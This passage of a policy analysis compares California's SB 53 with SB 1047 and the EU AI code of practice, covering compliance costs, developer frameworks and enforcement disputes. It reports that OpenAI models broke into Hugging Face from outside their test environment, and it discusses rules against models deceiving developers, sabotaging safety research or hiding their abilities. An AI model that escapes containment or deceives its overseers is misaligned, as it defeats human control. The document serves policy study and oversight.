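In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom said SB 1047 might give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, but not that it favoured incumbents. He still accepted that developers must adopt safety protocols, and he convened a group of experts to advise on a better law. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047.

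The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow many of its recommendations. The bill then became lighter still. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators made a series of changes "to address opposition concerns", most of them just before the final votes. They:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
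- cut the maximum fine from 10 million dollars to 1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold from 100 million dollars to 500 million;
- made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential;
- took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered.

The amended text is dated 5 September. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later, and the Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. The table compares Anthropic's requests from the year before with the two bills.

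| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides what its safety plan contains | Plan must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company decides, within a list of topics |
| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| No new regulator | New Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator |
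| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Contractors covered | Contractors not covered |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | Checks required | No checks |
| Liability after a catastrophe, depending partly on the quality of the plan | Included | Not included |

SB 53 closely matches the first five requests, but this may not be Anthropic's doing. Other companies and trade groups had attacked several of the same provisions, and the late amendments were concessions to the bill's opponents. SB 53 leaves out only the request on liability, potentially the most expensive one for Anthropic itself, so the final law was weaker than the one Anthropic had proposed.

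Anthropic had also moved towards stricter rules in one respect. In 2024 it wanted a state agency to be able to raise the computing threshold, which could only reduce the number of models covered. When it endorsed SB 53, it warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models. It also asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules.

The economic model of Lutz and colleagues suggests a different complaint, that a leading firm's early practice can cause the government to set too weak a standard. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, but it is hard to blame Anthropic's voluntary practices for the loss of the stronger bill. California's legislature had already passed SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it after Anthropic had told him it was probably worth having.

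### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A company that trains only smaller models is exempt from the frontier rules, whatever its revenue, and so is a start-up that only builds a product on someone else's model. A company above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has light duties. It must report serious incidents, follow the whistleblower rules, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. However, the clause on fines names only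 large frontier developers.

SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't escape the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with little revenue. A fast-growing start-up whose sales pass $500 million in March stays in the lighter category until the following January. SB 1047 would have been much harder on such a company because its duties depended on training costs instead of revenue. A start-up with no sales would have had every duty once it spent more than $100 million training a model of the required size.

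Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that the law should focus on the model's risk rather than the company's size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer with a powerful model. Newsom's expert group had cautioned against thresholds based on company size for the same reason. This is a good objection if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. But removing the threshold would have put the heavier duties on smaller companies, which critics of regulatory capture want to protect.

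### What was new, duty by duty

SB 53 centres on a safety framework that every large frontier developer must write, publish and follow. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including which capabilities would count as dangerous, what the company does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a reason for the change within 30 days.

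The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card with the same information is enough, so companies that already publish thorough ones have little extra to write.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and defines these incidents much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Wiener's office called the requirement to report such deception a world first.

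The same office receives summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models. The company sends these every three months unless it proposes another reasonable schedule. Internal use matters because a developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company and monthly updates on what the company has done in response. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their being punished, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

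Only the attorney general can seek fines, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. A company can be fined for missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements or failing to follow its own framework.

Anthropic wrote that the law would "formalize practices", giving safety frameworks and system cards as examples and naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having adopted similar approaches. It gave no examples for reporting incidents, summarising the risks of internal use or protecting whistleblowers. According to the law's own findings, the major developers have made frameworks standard practice, but not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

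Elon Musk's xAI was the clearest laggard. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) notes that the company drew criticism for opaque safety testing and a lack of public reporting after its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic content. The table shows the public evidence by mid-2025, including Wang and colleagues' findings from the end of 2024.

| Duty | Who already did it | Who did not | New even for the leaders |
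|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | Critics found xAI's safety practices opaque | A legal duty to follow it and explain changes |
| Transparency report | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google; Amazon and Meta also published safety evaluations | xAI, according to critics; Microsoft had no published safety evaluations at the end of 2024 | A deadline no later than release |
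| Incident reports | Some companies had promised to share risks with governments | No company had a duty to report to California | Deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No established public practice | No company had a duty to report to California | Regular confidential reports to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | OpenAI said staff could raise issues with any government agency | Practice elsewhere was less public | Anonymous channel with monthly updates; burden of proof on the company |
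| Fines | None for breaking a voluntary framework | All | Up to 1 million dollars per violation |

Companies may have logged incidents or studied the risks of internal use privately, so a lack of public evidence does not prove they did nothing. OpenAI's entry on whistleblowers needs a qualification because, until 2024, the company pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and it dropped those terms only after a public outcry.

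The law largely codified existing practice for the first two duties, which are also the ones where it is easiest to identify a particular developer that lagged behind. The other duties were new to nearly everyone, at least as legal requirements, so even Anthropic had to do some work. None of that work looks expensive compared with training a frontier model.

### The level playing field and its critics

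Wiener's office said SB 53 would turn voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field" and make the whole industry more accountable. Anthropic used the same phrase and warned that competition could lead developers to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes.

That argument about a level playing field is stronger for disclosure than for safety. A company can no longer gain an advantage by hiding its risk assessments, because its large competitors have to publish summaries of theirs too. But it can still spend less than they do on the tests, and it can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

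The trade groups that had objected to the revenue threshold had other complaints:

- A company could face a fine of 1 million dollars for a paperwork error, with no period in which to correct it. The groups wanted at least 60 days.
- Reports about internal use could expose sensitive information to hackers or foreign governments if the state failed to protect them.
- The law did not say clearly enough who was responsible when another company modified a model.
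- Existing whistleblower law was already adequate, and special rules for one industry would cause confusion.

The complaint about fines seems overstated, since the amount must reflect the severity of the violation and $1 million is only the maximum. The question of modified models is more serious, particularly for companies that release their weights. All of these complaints concern overhead and legal risk, which a company would face even if it already had an excellent framework. Anthropic would bear these costs along with everyone else.

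OpenAI, Google and Meta also lobbied against SB 53, warning of duplicated reporting and harm to innovation. Tran describes Anthropic as the only major developer to support it openly. The opposition from OpenAI and Google does not fit well with the argument that codification shifts costs. Both had frameworks and published safety evaluations, so both should have gained from a law that imposed costs mainly on companies like xAI. If they had expected only a small gain, they could have stayed silent and let Anthropic lobby for the bill.

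They may have valued the option to relax their safety practices more than Anthropic did, or feared that other states would add conflicting laws. OpenAI had preferred federal rules in 2024. Either way, they apparently expected the law to hurt them more than it would help them against their rivals.

Some opponents of SB 1047 were happier with SB 53. Tran lists Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, among those who praised it as more balanced. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener that SB 1047 would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry.

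### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark had described himself in an essay as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

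Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei published the statement about the exemption for smaller companies. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance's views on AI, and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company.

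The evidence from California gives little support to the charge that Anthropic was mainly responsible. Three advocacy groups, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, and labour unions and dozens of other organisations backed it. Anthropic had refused to support the original SB 1047 and only cautiously favoured the amended version. It endorsed SB 53 after legislators had made most of the important decisions about the text.

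The claim that Anthropic influenced the ideas behind the bills is easier to defend. Senator Scott Wiener's earlier proposal, SB 294, would have required developers to practise "responsible scaling", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Anthropic uses the same phrase in the name of its safety policy. A company that develops a practice first can shape the law without lobbying for it, because legislators need a working example to copy.

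Sacks's concern about start-ups doesn't fit SB 53 well, because few start-ups can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A start-up that does so has only light duties until its revenue passes 500 million dollars. But he was complaining about state regulation in general, and a start-up that sells AI products across the country may have to follow many other state laws. The law's findings also state that California may need further legislation for smaller companies if their models become dangerous, so a start-up could reasonably worry about future laws even if SB 53 requires little of it.

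### How much cost SB 53 can shift

The main limit on any cost shift is that each company writes its own framework. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the law sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company with a minimal safety programme can comply by describing it accurately. A court might expect more, since the framework must cover topics such as applying safeguards, but the text sets no minimum level of spending or testing.

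In the earlier invented example, a law that required the full safety programme added 3 million dollars to Firm A's costs and 38 million to Firm B's. Under a law like SB 53, B can keep its 5-million-dollar programme and publish a framework that describes it. Suppose both firms again pay 3 million for lawyers and paperwork, and B spends another 2 million on its first framework and risk summaries. The law then adds 3 million to A's costs and 5 million to B's, so the difference falls from 35 million to 2 million.

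These costs are fixed, so they would help A only if they drove B out of the market. Five million dollars is only 1 per cent of revenue for a company right at the threshold, so A gains nothing through step 5 of the critics' argument.

A may even face more legal risk than B, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. If A's framework contains 50 specific promises and B's contains five, A has ten times as many to break. That gives a careful company a reason to make its framework vaguer, which would be a bad result for a transparency law. SB 53 doesn't include the partial remedy proposed in Anthropic's July 2024 letter, which was to make the quality of a company's plan count if a catastrophe led to a lawsuit. Under that rule, a vague plan would have carried its own legal risk.

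A also keeps most of its freedom to relax its safety practices, because the law makes doing so more embarrassing but not illegal. A would therefore lose much less than the 6 million dollars in the earlier example.

Publicity could still raise B's costs. Suppose customers and recruits read the two frameworks, decide that B is careless and start to avoid it. If B responds by adding 10 million dollars to its safety programme, its total added cost rises from 5 million to 15 million dollars. That would be a real burden on a laggard, but it would come from people reacting to accurate information, as supporters of transparency hope they will.

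A could also profit because SB 53 leaves the difference between the two programmes in place and makes it easier to see, so A's safety premium could grow. If Anthropic expected to gain commercially from SB 53, this seems a more plausible route than raising its rivals' costs. This gain depends on customers caring about catastrophic risk and on Anthropic's framework being better than its rivals', and A would lose the advantage as soon as B caught up.

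## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Under SB 53, a company decides how much testing to do. The European Union's AI Act leaves less choice, because it requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a code of practice that supplies it. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the regulator in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

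### Binding duties and an optional method

The Act's lighter duties, on transparency and copyright, apply to providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The heavier duties apply only to providers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises.

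The code has a chapter each on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other methods.

Sources disagree about how much legal certainty a company gains by following the code. According to CSET and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), following it creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume the company complies with the Act. But the code's safety chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, links the presumption to a future European technical standard instead. Signing the code therefore probably brings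 a company goodwill and some ready-made arguments, roughly as Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes.

### How the experts drafted it

The Act itself called for the code, so no single party proposed it. The Commission appointed 13 experts, who started in September 2024 and took comments from some 1,000 participants, according to Euronews (2025). In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts responsible for the safety chapter said they had assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to meet the heavier duties. They warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission adjusted it.

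Developers had better access to the experts than anyone else. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes dedicated workshops for model developers. About 350 other organisations mostly had to submit written questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination be moved from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one, and the third draft made that change.

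The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk. The final text has 10, though some of the reduction may come from merging commitments. Other groups also had some success. The think tank interface wanted outside assessment of every model unless a four-week search found nobody qualified, and the final rule is close to that.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) argues that the Commission came to judge the code's success by whether big companies signed it, which let those companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. If so, the leading developers gained a lighter rule for all developers, including themselves. This outcome is closer to the danger in Lutz and colleagues' model, where the leader gets a weak standard, than to a cost shift.

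### What was existing practice and what was new

The code's basic structure came from the developers. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies had pledged to set risk thresholds, take measures to stay below them and assign responsibility for doing so. The code contains the same commitments in more detail and adds duties that few companies had accepted.

| Subject | Existing pledge or practice | What the code adds |
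|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Thresholds and safeguards, chosen by each company | Measurable risk tiers, a regular review and unredacted access for the regulator |
| Release decision | No rule in the 2023 White House commitments | Release only if the company finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria |
| Outside evaluation | A general promise to use outside experts | Independent evaluators for each new model, with some exemptions |
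| Serious incidents | Promises to share information about risks | A first report within two to 15 days |
| Security | Little published evidence | Protection against about ten skilled hackers with a budget of 1 million euros |

Outside evaluators must be financially independent of the company. They must have enough time, which the code suggests is at least 20 business days for most tests. After release, the company must give other independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. If these evaluators follow certain rules, the company can't take legal action against them for publishing what they find.

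A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The theft of model weights counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt, whereas under SB 53 it counts only if it leads to death or injury.

CSET concludes that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". It cites one review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism, and others in which almost none had defined an acceptable level of risk. Even the most careful developers therefore had to do more to meet the chapter's requirements. But each company chooses its own acceptable level of risk, so one with weaker safety practices could set a high level and still comply.

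The code's definitions limit that freedom. "Best practice" means the methods that providers accept as the best available, and "state of the art" goes beyond that. Frameworks and model evaluations must be at least state of the art. If one developer invents a better test, its competitors may soon have to match it, much as they would have under SB 1047's comparison clause. The developer also raises the standard for its own next AI model, which is the ratchet effect in Puller's model. It also loses more of its option to relax than under SB 53, because it can't simply publish a weaker framework and explain why.

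### What compliance costs

The most useful cost estimate, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), predates the code and comes from a think tank that favours stricter rules. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it assumed that a company would need five extra staff for three months, paid San Francisco salaries, and that larger models would take longer. It based the price of outside evaluation on interviews and comparable industries. It then added a flat 360,000 euros for documentation and quality management, drawn mainly from the Commission's figures.

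| Training compute (operations) | Investment per model | Added compliance cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 61 million euros | 0.8 million euros | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | 234 million euros | 1.0 million euros | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | 1,993 million euros | 1.4 million euros | 0.07% |

The estimate covers only spending beyond existing practice and assumes that every company already has a red-teaming programme. It therefore fits a company like Firm A in the earlier example. Firm B would first have to build the programme, and the table does not include that cost.

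The figures probably understate the code's cost, even for a company like A. The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, the strictest version then under discussion. The code has since added detailed duties on security, incident reporting and access for outside evaluators. The estimate also excludes sales lost while outside testing delays a release, and those losses could be far larger than any compliance cost in the table.

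Some cost estimates are much higher. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a Commission estimate of 6 to 10 per cent of investment and another study's figure of up to 17 per cent. Both concern "high-risk" systems, a separate category that includes some software for recruitment and credit scoring.

Across the table, investment rises 33-fold while the compliance cost less than doubles. This supports Sacks's complaint that large companies absorb fixed costs more easily, although a cost of 1.34 per cent would hardly drive any company out of the market.

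Small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, get modest relief. They can put less detail in their reports, give oversight to a single board member instead of a committee, and ask the regulator for help with outside evaluation, but they still have to run the tests. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a free template for the framework, which should save newcomers some drafting.

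A less obvious exemption favours established developers. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model", and models already on the market when the code appeared can serve as references without a full assessment. But the developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its weights, so it will usually have to use one of its own. Only established developers therefore had candidates from the first day, whatever their safety record. Their advantage shrinks as models improve, because the exemption doesn't cover a model materially more dangerous than its reference.

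### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that about 26 companies initially signed the code. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

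xAI signed the safety chapter alone. In a statement carried by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it "supports AI safety". It objected to other parts of the Act and the code as harmful to innovation, and called the copyright provisions overreach. It now has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any of the three chapters. It had called an early draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, and it argued publicly that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty for developers. According to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek haven't signed either.

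xAI accepted only the code's safety chapter, although critics had singled the company out for opaque testing. This suggests that a lack of existing practice doesn't explain the refusals. xAI's signature doesn't prove that it was ready to comply, since enforcement was still a year away, but its objections were to the other chapters.

Wang and colleagues had scored Meta just behind Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the code, on the White House promises about testing, security and reporting. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta announced its refusal to sign in February 2025, months before the text was final. They suggest that American companies withheld their signatures to show support for their own government, which opposed European digital rules.

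Copyright seems to have mattered more to the industry than testing did. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The objection about scope also had support outside the industry, in a legal critique on Verfassungsblog (2025) arguing that the third draft exceeded the Act's obligations.

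The pattern of signatures fits disputes over copyright, legal scope and politics better than it fits a split between careful developers and laggards. Cost may still have been a motive for Meta, because a company that faces an expensive new duty has an incentive to call it illegal.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these companies, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

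*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Some were about safety, while others were about copyright and transparency and were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or hadn't published summaries of their training data.

The leading developers still faced scrutiny after signing the code. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In September a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU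 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

A year earlier, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Less scrutiny looks doubtful for a signatory whose models cause an incident.

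### How a second route changes the cost shift

In the invented example, a law requiring the full 40-million-dollar programme adds 38 million to Firm B's costs. Suppose the code prescribes that programme, but B finds a different one that works equally well for 25 million. B already spends 5 million on safety, so it would spend another 20 million, plus the same 3 million of legal overhead and, say, 6 million to prove that its method is good enough. B's added cost would then be 29 million instead of 38 million. If A's added cost is still 3 million, the difference between the firms' added costs falls from 35 million to 26 million.

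B will refuse to sign as long as the proof costs less than 15 million. The option to refuse limits what a leading developer can gain by getting its own methods written into a code, because rivals can look for cheaper ones, but it can't remove the cost of becoming safer. If no adequate programme costs less than 40 million, B is better off signing. The AI Office could cut B's costs further by accepting a weaker programme, but the public would then get less protection.

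The cost of proving compliance without signing the code is mostly fixed, so this option benefits large companies most. Meta can pay lawyers and evaluators to defend its own approach, but a start-up will probably find it cheaper to sign. California's revenue threshold, by contrast, helps only small developers.

The value of this route also depends on how officials use the code. Nemitz and Oueslati expect that a company that refuses to sign will need extensive evidence that its alternative is sufficient, and CSET thinks the code will indicate the depth and rigour that regulators want from every company. If the AI Office compares each alternative with the code measure by measure, B will have to pay for both the full programme and the proof, 44 million in all, and refusing will save it nothing. The AI Office could make the proof cheaper by publishing which alternatives it has accepted and why,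 without revealing trade secrets.

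## SB 53 in its first year, and the laws of New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could enforce its own rules. Developers don't publish what they spend on compliance, so the best available evidence of the law's cost is the documents they wrote to comply with it. Judging by those documents, the law imposed little cost on the developers with the weakest practices. OpenAI, which had one of the better frameworks, was the first developer to be prominently accused of breaking the law. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Illinois has added the outside audits that California dropped.

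### What developers wrote to comply

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. Anthropic described much of it as an evolution of practices "we've followed for years". Critics say something similar about the law's proposers.

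The law firm ZwillGen warned developers that they might still have to make their existing safety protocols more specific and gather them into a single framework, and that a misleading statement could now bring civil liability. A company has to pay for this drafting and legal review even if its testing is already excellent.

Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. According to the news site TensorFeed (2026), OpenAI made the same split in May 2026 by publishing a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Anthropic says the law prevents developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly". But a company with two documents can put its strongest promises in the voluntary one, and it can presumably drop those later without justifying the change to California. Firm A in the earlier example would then keep nearly all of its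 freedom to relax its safety practices.

xAI, which critics had singled out for opaque testing, dated its framework 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect. In that document, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.

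The second condition is loose, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would pass. For cyberattacks, xAI set no numerical threshold and relied on its basic policy of training models to refuse clearly criminal requests. It explained that outside tests had found its models worse at hacking than a human professional.

Six months later, xAI (2026) replaced the framework and dropped both numbers. The company now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", with a margin for safety. But the new version also adds large-scale manipulation to the list of risks and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI now plans for attackers backed by governments, whereas before it had claimed only to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its secrets.

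The new promise is also much easier to keep. Anyone with the test results can check whether an answer rate is below 1 in 20, but a court would struggle to say whether xAI had really found a risk acceptable. So the risk of being fined for breaking a promise gave a laggard, too, a reason to be vague.

California's law was not solely responsible for either document. xAI described the December version as "last updated", so it may have built on an earlier policy. The June version draws heavily on the EU's code of practice. xAI had signed the code's safety chapter, and the duties underlying the code became enforceable five weeks after the June version.

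### How outsiders graded the results

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, so xAI's grade reflects its December framework.

| Company | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
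| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but the institute concluded that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, and the institute credited it with describing its risks in more detail. xAI's grade fell from D to F, partly because the panel saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The institute also said xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. That is a little harsh, because xAI called its two numbers criteria for deployment, though it didn't explain what would happen if a model failed them.

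The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and one of its seven reviewers founded Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, so the panel was not neutral about how much safety work is enough. The panel's ranking is more useful here than its absolute grades. It suggests that a company could publish a framework under SB 53 and still fall far short of the leading companies' safety standards. Neither of xAI's documents commits it to a particular level of spending. This fits the earlier estimate, in which Firm B pays a few million dollars for paperwork and keeps its small safety programme.

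SB 53 may have cost the companies at the bottom nothing. The institute urged Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full safety frameworks. The law isn't limited to Californian companies, but it requires a framework only from those above both its computing and revenue thresholds, and some or all of the four may fall below one of them. If so, the law did not narrow the widest gaps in safety practice, and it gave Anthropic no cost advantage over the companies furthest behind.

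The gap in coverage could grow. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the efficiency of AI algorithms has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, 32 months after a model is trained with 10²⁶ operations, another developer could match it using a quarter as many. That developer would have no duties under the law, although the first developer had all of them. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

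The foundation generally prefers light regulation, but it called SB 53 a better first step than SB 1047. Its main worry about cost was that large developers must send the state quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed, which burdens careful developers as well as careless ones.

California could still make SB 53 more demanding in how it implements the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats several basic questions as open, including which companies such laws should cover and how detailed those companies' safety frameworks should be. A framework with little detail that satisfied the law in 2026 might not satisfy it later.

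### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards to stop models in that category from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

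Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. The allegation, which before 2026 would have concerned only a broken promise, was now also that OpenAI had violated SB 53.

OpenAI denied the allegation, saying it needed the safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal safety advisers agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

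Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

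The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This seems the strongest objection, because SB 53 makes it easy for a company to change its framework. Adding one sentence could have prevented the dispute, although OpenAI would have had to tell the public that the safeguards applied to fewer models than some readers thought.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public had no official answer about whose reading was right. A fine of at most $1 million per violation would hardly matter to OpenAI, and the bad publicity probably hurt the company more.

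xAI's framework at the time contained no comparable promise about models that are good at hacking. If xAI had released the same model with the same precautions, the Midas Project would have had much less to accuse it of. Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". For a company that promises little, the floor is lower still. Here the law exposed a leader to a legal risk that a laggard had avoided by writing less, the reverse of what the codification argument predicts.

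### Why a break-in did not have to be reported

OpenAI did not have to tell California about its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in hurt nobody and caused no damage on that scale.

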